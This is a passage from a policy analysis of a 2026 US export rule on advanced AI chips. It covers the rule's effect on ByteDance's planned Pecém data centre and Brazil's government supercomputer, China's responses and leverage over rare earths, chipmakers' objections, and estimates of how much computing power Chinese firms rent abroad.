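The exemption for recommender systems therefore helps TikTok less than it appears to, because BIS attached it to the remote access control. The separate licence requirement for Brazil has no such exemption, so a seller needs a licence for any advanced AI chip going to Omnia, even one that will only run a recommender system. Machado da Costa (2026) makes the same point in the headline *Exceção dos EUA não garante chips para data center do TikTok* ("US exemption does not guarantee chips for TikTok data centre").

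Folha de S.Paulo reports a more hopeful view, that ByteDance may avoid the restrictions through an exemption for the kind of technology social media companies use. The newspaper describes this technology as less sophisticated, but the exemption depends on what the chips are used for, so a recommender system qualifies even on Nvidia's newest chips, and a chatbot doesn't, even on older H100s. ByteDance could also do part of the work without these licences, on processors too weak to fall under the export controls.

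It is also unclear how much of TikTok counts as a recommender system. The part that chooses the next video clearly does, and the part that chooses advertisements probably does. TikTok also uses AI to find banned content, translate captions and generate video effects. If BIS reads the exemption narrowly, a data centre that serves only TikTok could still need the remote access licence.

Training would remove the doubt, because a language model is not a recommender system. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs about 16,000 H100s for three months, and their servers would draw about 20 megawatts, or only 7% of Pecém's 300. Before ByteDance could start such a run on chips that had arrived for TikTok, Omnia would need a licence, and it could apply only if it knew about the run. ByteDance has said that the site is not designed for training, but Omnia's lenders and BIS will probably want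 a binding promise and a way to check it.

The 90-day period for existing services does not help either company, since a data centre under construction has no service to continue.

Michelle Nie Duncan, who studies AI policy at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Bloomberg that the rule would make Chinese investment in Brazilian data centres more complex but not impossible, because Nvidia and other exporters can still apply for licences.

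The uncertainty has already affected the project's finances. Around September, a group of banks including BNP Paribas, Citigroup, Santander, Bank of China and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China began looking for other lenders to share a US$1.2 billion loan to Omnia, hoping to finish in November. After BIS issued the rule, some banks that had approved their part suspended it, and they must now reassess the regulatory risk and the customer. Their caution makes sense, because a lender to Omnia depends on ByteDance paying for capacity that it may not be able to fill with chips. Construction continues, according to a person familiar with the project. Machado da Costa reports that the restrictions have also affected US$480 million of ByteDance-linked financing in Asia.

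### Does Pecém explain the listing?

The Brazilian Report's theory does not fit easily with BIS's reason for listing the five countries, which was diversion. ByteDance would use the chips on site at Pecém, and the remote access control covers that use in every country outside the United States. TikTok also has data centres in Norway, Finland and Ireland, none of which is on the list.

The exemption for recommender systems weakens this objection. If Omnia bought the chips and ByteDance used them only for TikTok's recommendations, the remote access control would not apply, and neither would the older licence for Chinese-owned companies, at least on the operators' reading of it. Without listing Brazil, BIS might have had no say over the chips for ByteDance's largest foreign data centre. Gaining that say is a plausible motive for the listing, though no American official has confirmed it.

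Evidence of smuggling would be a simpler explanation, and BIS may have some it has not published. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, points out that BIS identifies no Brazilian company and no case of diversion in Brazil, and calls the listing preventive. Brazil would also be a roundabout route for chips from Taiwan to China, although smugglers care about weak paperwork as well as distance.

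Weak export controls could be enough for a listing, even without a known case. Folha de S.Paulo's *Compra de supercomputador de IA por Lula dependerá de aval* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had already criticised Brazil's controls in documents. When BIS reviews licence applications, it will consider how effective those controls are and how far Brazil cooperates with American enforcement. The same article reports that Brazil has stayed out of Pax Silica, an American initiative to make technology trade with China harder. That cannot be decisive, because Singapore has joined Pax Silica and is still on the list.

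Brazil's government has also moved closer to Chinese suppliers. On 20 August it announced an AI plan worth R$2.5 billion (about US$450 million) that included a partnership with a Chinese technology company, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026). The company is Huawei, which has been on the US Entity List since 2019. By the end of August, a small group in Washington was drafting the chip rule. The timing is consistent with a link between the two but doesn't establish one.

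Another possible reason is the poor relationship between the two presidents. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, citing the prosecution of his ally, former president Jair Bolsonaro. Brazilians re-elected Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in October 2026, a few weeks before BIS issued the rule. Bjorn Beam of the consultancy Arcano Research told Folha that Trump had not wanted Lula to win and might now want to show strength. However, Beam was discussing how Washington would treat a Brazilian licence application, not why it listed Brazil. A political grudge would also not explain why the other four countries were listed, and work on the rule began before the election, though Brazil could have been a late addition.

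Pecém is the best of these explanations for why BIS chose Brazil over, say, Mexico or Chile, because it is a specific project large enough for Washington to notice. Brazil's weak export controls may have made the listing easier to justify. Both explanations are inferences from circumstances, since BIS has not published its reasons.

### The government's supercomputer

The Brazilian government's first public response was cautious. On 17 November it was assessing the rule's effects, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Officials from the science and foreign ministries were blunter when they spoke to Folha anonymously, saying it made no sense to treat a government as a suspected smuggler.

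They were thinking of a planned supercomputer in Macaíba, near the north-eastern city of Natal, for training and running large language models. The August plan includes almost R$1 billion for it, and Lula's government expects it to be among the ten most powerful in the world. The seller will need a licence, because BIS makes no exception for governments.

The tender leaves Brazil few ways to avoid the licence. Folha de S.Paulo reports that its wording limits the chip suppliers to Nvidia and AMD. The first version named Nvidia software, and a correction in September added AMD's equivalent and allowed comparable tools from others. The French company Bull builds AI supercomputers, but it uses American-designed chips made in Taiwan, so buying from Bull would still require the licence.

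Beam expects Washington to approve the sale and ask for concessions. He thinks a government research machine with clear limits on who can use it makes a strong case, but the decision can become political. The Commerce Department issues the licence, and the departments of State, Defense and Energy can review it. If they disagree, the case goes to cabinet level and finally to the president. Alcides Peron, who teaches international relations at the University of Campinas, is certain that Brazil will have to explain its contract with Huawei. He adds that the Chinese company offered to transfer technology on terms that Brazil would struggle to get elsewhere.

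The rule did not cause the supercomputer's present delay. On 29 October, more than two weeks before BIS acted, the foundation in charge of the purchase cancelled the session for opening bids and ordered another revision of the specifications. *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027* (Queiroz, 2026) explains that suppliers must get 35 working days to bid once the new version is out, which pushes the choice of supplier into 2027. The pause could be useful, because the government can now specify in the tender who bears the cost if BIS refuses a licence or takes months to decide, and which users will have access to the machine.

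### Tax breaks that depend on an American licence

Brazil has spent years trying to attract data centres. Taxes on imported servers were one of its main disadvantages, since the chips account for most of the cost of an AI data centre. In September 2026 Lula signed a law suspending taxes on imported data-centre equipment, and after his re-election he promised to speed up investment. But the tax break does not help a company whose supplier cannot get permission to ship the servers.

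Queiroz sees a further problem for Redata, the government's programme of tax incentives for data centres, because American-owned competitors in Brazil are exempt from the country licence. In return, BIS requires monthly reports on the American company's equipment, covering its computing power, the quantities, the recipients and everyone involved in the transaction. The reports are a burden, but they are predictable, so a company can plan a building around them more easily than around a licence decision that may go to the president.

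The columnist Edney Souza, in *Data center no Brasil*, also argues that the rule targets the computing that Brazil wants to sell abroad, and uses Pecém as the example. A data centre for Brazilian hospitals and banks has few customers that would interest the US government, but one that depends on foreign customers has to find out who owns each of them, and some of the largest potential customers are Chinese.

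### The argument over dependence

The rule has revived an older argument in Brazil about relying on foreign technology. Aragon (2026) writes in *Brasil na mira da guerra dos chips* that the country knew its vulnerabilities but built no protection against them. Queiroz calls the supercomputer a contradiction because Brazil is buying it to depend less on foreign computing, but a foreign government can decide whether it arrives.

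The criticism is fair, but Brazil had no easy way to protect itself. No country makes the most advanced AI chips without foreign technology, and a Brazilian industry that could compete with Nvidia and TSMC would take decades and far more than R$2.5 billion. A more realistic defence is to buy from rival suppliers, as the August plan did. La República's *Brasil crea iniciativa de supercomputadoras con IA* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how Brazil divided its supercomputer projects between China and the United States. But each supplier's government may object to the other supplier. Peron expects the new rule to make this approach harder, because Washington can now ask about the Chinese half of the plan before it approves the American half.

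Some critics doubt that more data centres would make Brazil less dependent. The computer scientist Nina da Hora told Folha in November that the centres use Brazilian resources without contributing to the country's development. This criticism could apply to Pecém, which would use Brazilian land and electricity to show videos to people in other countries. Its supporters can point to the investment and new demand for wind power.

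Lula's own answer is to build up Brazilian ability. When he announced the supercomputer, he said neither the Chinese nor the Americans were better than Brazilians. The August plan sets aside more than R$1.3 billion for advanced computing and chip development. The November rule affects that spending too, because its stricter presumption for chip factories also covers Brazilian designers.

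## The argument that the controls will backfire

China's government and American chip companies both argue that controls like the November rule will end up hurting the United States. Beijing threatens to retaliate, while the chip companies fear that revenue from the customers they lose will fund their Chinese rivals' research. Their interests also conflict, because Beijing wants China to stop depending on the chips that Nvidia wants to keep selling there.

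### Beijing's objections

Two Chinese ministries responded on 17 November, the day after BIS issued the rule. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", Beijing's usual term for American law that reaches people and companies outside the United States, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said Washington was interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, in a statement printed in full in 每日经济新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026).

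The objection to American jurisdiction is serious. Suppose a Malaysian company buys chips made in Taiwan, installs them in Johor and rents them to a company in Beijing. Neither company is American, and the chips never enter the United States. Governments normally regulate what happens on their own territory and what their own citizens and companies do. The United States claims jurisdiction because the chips' makers used American technology, and it keeps that claim however often the chips change hands. Germany could claim jurisdiction by the same reasoning, since the machines that print the chips contain German optics. American allies have also objected to this kind of reach, and since 1996 the European Union has forbidden European companies to comply with certain American sanctions.

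But China has written a similar rule. In October 2025 its commerce ministry announced that foreign companies would need Chinese permission to export some products made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the products' value. It planned to review exports for the most advanced chips case by case. Beijing suspended the rule before that part took effect, but it would not have written the rule if it rejected long-arm jurisdiction on principle.

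The commerce ministry also accused Washington of departing from an "important consensus" between the two presidents, but did not say which one. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists what Trump and Xi agreed at their earlier meetings in 2026: new bodies for trade and investment, a framework for cutting tariffs on US$30 billion of goods, better communication about AI risks and a longer trade truce. None of these is a promise about chip exports. The ministry may have meant a private understanding, or that a new restriction three days before a summit went against the spirit of the talks.

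### How China could retaliate

China's most powerful way to retaliate is through its control of rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Several of them go into the strong magnets in electric cars, drones and fighter jets, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with Trump, China began requiring export licences for seven of them. Within weeks Ford had to close a factory in Chicago for about a week because it lacked magnets.

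China announced wider controls that October, including the 0.1% rule, but suspended them after Trump and Xi agreed a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea. The truce was due to end on 10 November 2026, but in September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an extension to 10 January 2027 (ChinaTechNews, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). He said China was buying the soybeans it had promised to buy but falling short on other farm products. A week before BIS issued the chip rule, Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* that Beijing had extended its suspension of the controls.

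If the truce lapses, the suspended controls will return automatically, according to Alternet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026), an article from The Conversation. Beijing could therefore retaliate in January without announcing anything new. Beijing would find it harder to present this as a reply to the chip rule alone, but the returning controls would give American manufacturers a reason to press Washington for concessions.

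China's rare-earth controls could backfire in the same way the chip industry fears American controls will, because customers who cannot rely on a supplier look for another. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2025, the US Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which owns the only large rare-earth mine in the United States. New mines and refineries take years to build, so China's threat to withhold supplies remains strong for now, but each time China uses it, other countries have more reason to pay for alternatives.

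China could also restrict exports of its own AI technology. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but does not cover foreigners' use of them through a website or app. The draft also exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

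The draft came a month before the November rule, so it cannot be a reply to that rule. It is a fairly weak threat to the United States, since American companies can keep using the Chinese models already published. It could matter more to Chinese companies with data centres abroad. If Alibaba wanted to install a restricted model on a large cluster of rented Nvidia chips in Johor, it would need Beijing's permission to send the model there, and the data centre would need Washington's permission to serve it.

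### What China has done since 16 November

By early December Beijing had apparently taken no countermeasure aimed at the rule. The commerce ministry had asked for talks and threatened to act if Washington were to "insist on going its own way", according to the English version in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect two days later, which could be read as meeting that condition, but the wording lets Beijing decide when Washington has gone too far.

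That same day, 19 November, Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen. Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which Ng says he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The summit brought no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology (EconoTimes, *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved*, 2026). On 1 December the commerce ministry protested again, but over a separate dispute about an American warning on the risks of doing business in China (王, *商务部：坚决反对美发布所谓中国“商业风险提示”*, 2026).

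The threat was credible. In August China answered American telecoms restrictions with tighter export controls on drones, a security review of imported printers and copiers, and measures against six US entities, according to *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (于, 2026). The ministry called the package "overall restrained" and warned of more if Washington added new restrictions. If Beijing follows the same pattern, it will target goods unrelated to AI chips.

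Beijing also has good reasons to wait. BIS can still change the rule, and data centres with existing Chinese customers have until 17 February to get a licence. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) think Xi has gained more than Trump from the year's meetings, so Xi may not want to disrupt them. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, expects much to depend on talks before the truce ends. Those talks could soften the rule in exchange for rare earths or farm purchases, which would support Beijing's view that pressure works.

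### The chip sellers' case

American chip companies developed their objections in earlier disputes. When the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the main US trade body for chipmakers, complained that officials had not properly consulted the industry and were ceding markets to competitors. Nvidia said the rule threatened to squander America's technological lead. That rule was much broader, but the complaint about consultation also applies to the November rule, because BIS put it into force three days after issuing it and asked for comments afterwards.

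Jensen Huang, the industry's best-known critic of chip controls (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026), resigned from Nvidia only days before the rule came out. The scandal over his ties to Megaspeed's former head has made his arguments easier to dismiss, but they do not depend on his conduct. On the eve of the Shenzhen summit, The Business Times (*AI chips, rare earths and trade*, 2026) expected American technology executives to press for more leniency for their companies in China.

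Their main economic argument is that lost sales would leave less money for research. Designing a new generation of chips costs billions of dollars however many the company sells, so every extra sale helps to pay for the next design. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia spent $12.9 billion on research and development, about 10% of its revenue. At that rate, losing its sales to China, which were $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026, would reduce its research spending by about $240 million a quarter. If those customers bought from Huawei instead, their money would help to fund a rival's research.

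So far, sales elsewhere have made up for lost sales to China. In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group predicted that a complete ban on sales to Chinese customers would cost American chip companies 37% of their revenue within a few years. Washington never imposed a complete ban, so the forecast has not been fully tested. But Nvidia's revenue grew almost fivefold in the two years after the first AI chip controls because demand rose rapidly in the rest of the world. As long as other customers will buy every chip Nvidia can get made, refusing a Chinese customer costs it little. If that demand fell, the argument that lost Chinese sales will reduce research spending would become much stronger.

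The industry also warns that customers will "design out" American chips by building their products around another supplier's. This matters more for AI chips than for simple components, because programmers write much of their code for CUDA, Nvidia's software. A developer that moves to Huawei's chips has to adapt its programs and retrain its engineers, after which it has less reason to come back. In October 2025 Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero, although the company has since sold some H200s there.

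This argument applies particularly well to the November rule. While Chinese developers rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia, they kept writing for CUDA and so remained dependent on American technology, even when they could not buy the chips at home. The rule still lets them rent small clusters or use chips in the United States, but a company that can no longer train its largest models on Nvidia chips abroad has good reason to adapt its software to Chinese chips.

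The third complaint is that sudden rules make American suppliers look unreliable. One example is Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. In April 2025 Washington unexpectedly required a licence for it, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could not sell. Three months later the administration said it would grant licences after all. Customers in the five countries have now had a similar experience. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule. The figure suggests how quickly a rule can disrupt plans, though some of that business may only be late, and other customers may take over the cancelled capacity.

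If BIS announced a control six months ahead, Chinese companies could sign contracts and fill data centres before it began, so officials have a reason to give little notice. BIS could still have reduced the harm in other ways, for example by exempting small orders from the five-country licence, since one server for a Brazilian university is not enough to build a large cluster secretly.

### Why American cloud companies have different interests

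Companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell computing power, and the exemption for American-owned buyers gives them an advantage over local competitors in the five countries. Amazon and Google also design their own AI chips, so they do not share all of Nvidia's worries about losing customers to other chips.

Large cloud companies and chipmakers were already divided before the November rule. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon supported the Gain AI Act, which Nvidia opposed. The act would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American customers before selling them to China. Large cloud companies benefit from getting chips first, whereas chipmakers want as many buyers as possible competing for their products.

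American cloud companies gain from only some parts of the rule. The remote access control covers them too, so they may lose large Chinese customers at their foreign data centres. In the five countries, they also depend on their suppliers to file the reports that the exemption requires. The separate licence for those countries may matter less to Nvidia than it seems, because Nvidia earns the same from a chip whether it goes into an American-owned data centre in Johor or a Malaysian-owned one. The cloud companies can gain even if the total number of chips falls, which would hurt Nvidia.

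### Would losing access speed up Chinese chipmaking?

The claim that controls strengthen China's chip industry has four steps, and supporters of the controls have a reply to each.

| Step | The case that controls backfire | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies lose access to American chips | Renting abroad was a legal way to use even Nvidia's newest chips | Beijing also keeps American chips out, by restricting imports of the H200 |
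| They want more Chinese chips | Developers who cannot rent Nvidia chips will train at home on what they can get | Chinese chipmakers already have more orders than they can fill |
| Chinese chips improve faster | Higher sales pay for research and new factories | Factories and machines are scarce, and customers are not |
| Washington loses leverage | It cannot threaten to withhold chips that China no longer needs | A delay of several years is worth more than a threat Washington never carries out |

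Beijing does not dispute the first step of the argument. Guo's statement that the rule harms Chinese companies and the industry's claim that it helps China can both be right, because the rule hurts some Chinese companies and helps others. ByteDance wants to rent the best chips it can, and when it cannot, Huawei gains a customer. A Chinese AI developer could fall behind its American competitors for years while China's chip industry grows.

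The second step already has some support. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese AI companies may move their training back to China and use foreign data centres mainly to run finished models. Training in China would increase demand for Chinese chips, unless Beijing lets in many more H200s.

Supporters of controls answer that China would pursue self-sufficiency whatever the United States did. China set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first controls on AI chips, and made chips a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. Its restrictions on the H200 are stronger evidence, because the United States had agreed to allow sales and China chose to limit purchases. If the United States dropped its controls, Chinese officials would probably still push companies towards Chinese chips.

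The industry is probably right that the controls made China's effort larger, but it is wrong if it implies that there would have been little effort without them. The first round of the national fund raised about 139 billion yuan, and the third, in 2024, raised 344 billion. Several things changed in that decade, but American restrictions gave officials a strong argument for spending more. The restrictions also persuaded private companies, which had preferred Nvidia's better products, to try Chinese ones.

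The most important disagreement is about the third step. Garcia Herrero points out that Chinese AI chips compete with phone and car chips for limited capacity at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. More orders from ByteDance do not increase that capacity. To make the most advanced chips efficiently, manufacturers use extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine circuits using very short-wavelength light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Dutch government has not let it ship any to China. SMIC therefore has to print fine circuits in several passes on older machines, which takes longer and spoils more chips. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese-owned designers to avoid this bottleneck by ordering from TSMC through a company in Southeast Asia.

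This is a good reply for the next few years, since extra demand for a product in short supply mostly raises its price. Over a longer period, the higher price helps Chinese companies pay for factories and for research into the machines they cannot import. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. Someone who expects the race for advanced AI to be decided by 2030 can accept that risk more easily than someone thinking about the chip market of 2040.

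The reply also depends on limiting China's access to chipmaking machines. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on them, but ASML and Tokyo Electron have long sold China large numbers of older models, and the Dutch and Japanese governments decide how strictly to limit those sales. If Washington restricted rentals while Chinese factories could still buy the equipment to expand, Chinese chipmakers would gain customers and could increase production to supply them.

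## How much computing power China rents abroad and what losing it would cost

The effect the remote access control can have depends on how many American chips Chinese companies rent. If they rent only a few, the rule heavily burdens data centres around the world for little gain. No government or company publishes the total, so researchers have had to estimate it. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, reports that none of the four major American cloud companies would reveal what share of their computing power serves Chinese customers.

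### Counting the rented chips

Several newspapers have relied on an October 2026 study by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls. IFP added up the chips that China makes, imports legally, smuggles in and rents through foreign cloud services, and expressed the total in H100 equivalents. 정 (2026) reports in *"中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* that IFP expected China to have the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s at the end of 2026, about 1 million of them rented. If pre-rule trends had continued, the total would have reached 8.8 million a year later, with 2.8 million rented. Garcia Herrero quotes IFP's rented share as 23% for 2026 and 32% for 2027. The 2026 share is approximate, since the rounded totals give 22% and 정 gives 24%.

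The 2027 forecast is much less certain, because it assumes that Chinese companies would have nearly tripled their renting in a year. Nvidia had started to limit such rentals even before the November rule. Downing (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, that Nvidia's partners faced a quota of 51% for non-Chinese customers. Still, the forecast gives an idea of how much Chinese companies were counting on foreign data centres. Renting accounts for 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100s that IFP expected China to add in 2027.

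ChinaTalk converts each chip into H100s by dividing its top speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, so a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. This ignores memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is. Nvidia's H20, for example, counts as only 15% of an H100, although ChinaTalk thinks it may be the better chip for running finished models.

| Where the computing power comes from | Median estimate, in H100s | Range |
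|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

To estimate the rented chips, ChinaTalk listed the clusters it knew about and gave each a range of possible sizes, using tender documents and press reports. It added a multiplier to account for undiscovered clusters. It then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges, added up each set, and took the median total. The multiplier is the weakest part of the estimate because there is no direct evidence for it.

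ChinaTalk and IFP both estimate that China rents about a million H100s, but this is 36% of China's computing power in ChinaTalk's count and 23% in IFP's. The shares differ mainly because ChinaTalk puts the total at 2.8 million in April, while IFP puts it at 4.6 million at the end of the year. The share therefore depends as much on how many chips China owns as on how many it rents. If ChinaTalk's other medians are right, its range for rented chips is 25% to 50% of the total. Using the higher median for smuggled chips in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), 660,000, would lower ChinaTalk's rented share only from 36% to 34%.

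There are two checks on ChinaTalk's total. A colleague separately estimated the computing power that China's models seem to need and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100s. And a reader pointed to a Chinese official's statement that the country had 1,590,000 petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025. One petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations a second, about the speed of an H100 on 16-bit numbers. If the official was counting 16-bit operations inside China, the figure equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million total of ChinaTalk's first three rows. Neither check provides much evidence about the rented chips in particular.

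King (2026) writes in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of American cloud computing power could already be increasing China's AI computing power by more than 60%. By ChinaTalk's median estimates, rented chips add about 56% to the 1.8 million H100s in China. The low end of ChinaTalk's range for rented chips is 600,000 H100s, almost 800 times the limit in the remote access control. China therefore very likely rents enough for the rule to matter.

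### Why the two estimates of 32% measure different things

Garcia Herrero also made an estimate of her own, which is easy to confuse with IFP's. She estimates that 32% of the live data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China. IFP's forecast for 2027 happens to be 32% as well, but the two percentages have nothing in common except the number:

IFP's share = computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad ÷ all the computing power they can use

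Garcia Herrero's share = China-linked data centre capacity in the four countries ÷ all live data centre capacity there

If American companies doubled the four countries' capacity for their own use, Garcia Herrero's share would halve. IFP's share would stay the same, because ByteDance and the others would still rent as many chips as before. If Huawei made a million more chips, IFP's share would fall and Garcia Herrero's would not change.

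Her base case of 32% uses the owners and tenants she could identify. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%, but this upper bound is implausible because some of those tenants are bound to be local banks or American software companies. The base case could be too low because it may miss Chinese tenants who rent through a broker, or too high because it counts buildings with a Chinese owner, whatever their tenants' nationality. Data centre capacity also includes ordinary servers that store files or run websites, so neither percentage can be converted into a number of AI chips.

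The estimate is more useful for judging how exposed the host countries are. In Malaysia and Thailand, more than 45% of capacity is linked to China. Southeast Asia's share of China's overseas rental demand is more relevant to China's own loss, and data that Garcia Herrero cites put it at about two-thirds. If the same share applies to IFP's figure of one million H100s, about 670,000 would be in the region and 330,000 elsewhere.

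### Who rents the chips, and for what

ByteDance is probably the largest customer. Its cluster with the American cloud company Oracle in Johor is the biggest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented chips. ByteDance has also worked with Nvidia through Aolani Cloud. Nscale, a British company that rents out AI chips, includes ByteDance and Tencent among its Chinese customers. It has about $3 billion of leases with Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026).

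ByteDance uses foreign chips to train models and to run services. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), ByteDance and Alibaba seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers* reports that training abroad became more common after April 2025, when Washington restricted sales of the H20 to China. Much of ByteDance's computing for TikTok is for recommending videos, which the remote access control exempts, so the rule threatens the company's model training far more than its video feed.

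Other Chinese companies have signed similar leases. Under the Nscale deal, Tencent is to use 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia, about 30 times the limit. Tencent has also agreed to lease 100,000 chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia, according to China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026). If each is as fast as a B200, together they equal about 250,000 H100s, a quarter of the computing power IFP estimates China rents. One contract can therefore change the national estimate considerably, though the chips in a signed lease may not be running yet.

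Smaller developers rent as well. In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that the start-up Moonshot had got around American export controls by training its Kimi K3 model on GB300 chips in Thailand. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026) reports the accusation but adds that renting such chips was mostly legal at the time.

People in the data centre business told Caijing that many Chinese AI companies now train their models abroad and run them at home. Training needs the fastest chips, which are scarce in China, but weaker chips are often enough to run a trained model. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data centre operator GDS, told Asia Times that American controls restrict shipments of chips but not the movement of data or trained models.

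The delay in sending data between China and a distant data centre probably does little to hinder large training runs on rented chips. During training, the chips exchange results thousands of times with other chips in the same building, while the engineers only need to send in the program and data and check on progress. A delay of a tenth of a second between Beijing and Johor hardly matters for that. ChinaTalk doubts that the chips are much use for such runs because of the delay, but a reader objected and saw a greater obstacle in Chinese rules against sending users' data abroad, which may stop a company from training on its customers' conversations there.

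The rule also does little to stop other companies from running Chinese models on American chips. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that America's chips and cloud services help these models spread. When a Chinese developer publishes its model's weights, a Malaysian or American operator can install the model and sell its answers to customers. The Chinese developer rents nothing, so the remote access control does not apply. The developer would lose the income it could earn by running the model, but the model could still become popular abroad.

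### Could Chinese chips replace them?

Huawei's best chips are much slower than Nvidia's. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, estimated in June 2026 that Nvidia's lead was five to eight times and could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, released a few months earlier, was slower than Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Garcia Herrero finds that two other chips, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590, perform 55% to 75% below the H100. A buyer would need two to four of them to replace one H100, and about six to ten to replace one B200.

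Such comparisons depend on how performance is measured. ChinaTalk counts an older Huawei chip, the Ascend 910C, as 77% of an H100, but it uses advertised speeds and warns that Chinese chips may not reach them. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says that practitioners at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July repeatedly described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind. It also found that Chinese companies still relied largely on Blackwell chips, which they accessed through partners abroad, to train their leading models.

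Huawei may be catching up faster than its critics expected. Before the H200 decision, the Institute for Progress (IFP) wrote that Huawei planned to match the H200 no earlier than the last quarter of 2027. Huawei has since moved its Ascend 960DT training chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026). If the 960DT is the chip IFP had in mind, Huawei could match the H200 almost a year sooner. By then, Nvidia's customers outside China will have moved on to faster chips.

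Huawei's output is a bigger problem than speed. Feith cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. At 2.5 H100s to a B300, Huawei's output equals roughly 150,000 to 400,000 H100s a year. Even at the top of that range, it would need two and a half years to replace the million that Chinese companies rent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar conclusion from deliberately generous assumptions. If Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, their combined computing power would be 4% of Nvidia's in the first year and 2% in the second. The share would fall because Nvidia is growing faster.

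Epoch AI also puts Huawei below 4% in 2026, according to ServerNews, and considers a shortage of high-bandwidth memory the main obstacle. A factory that makes more processors cannot sell them as AI chips until it has enough of this memory to mount beside them.

Other Chinese companies add to the supply, but China is still short of chips. China Money Network puts the Chinese chip companies' supply at 3.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a million of them made abroad, and demand at more than five million. Many of the 3.5 million are weak; ChinaTalk counts 470,000 chips from Alibaba's chip unit as equivalent to only 70,500 H100s. Companies can make up for this by connecting thousands of slower chips, though this takes more electricity and engineering work. DeepSeek and Zhipu are reportedly building large data centres with Huawei chips. These clusters will be most useful for running models. If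 companies move that work to Chinese chips, they free some of their Nvidia chips for training, so even slow Chinese chips can indirectly offset some of the loss of computing power rented abroad.

### Buying American chips or renting elsewhere

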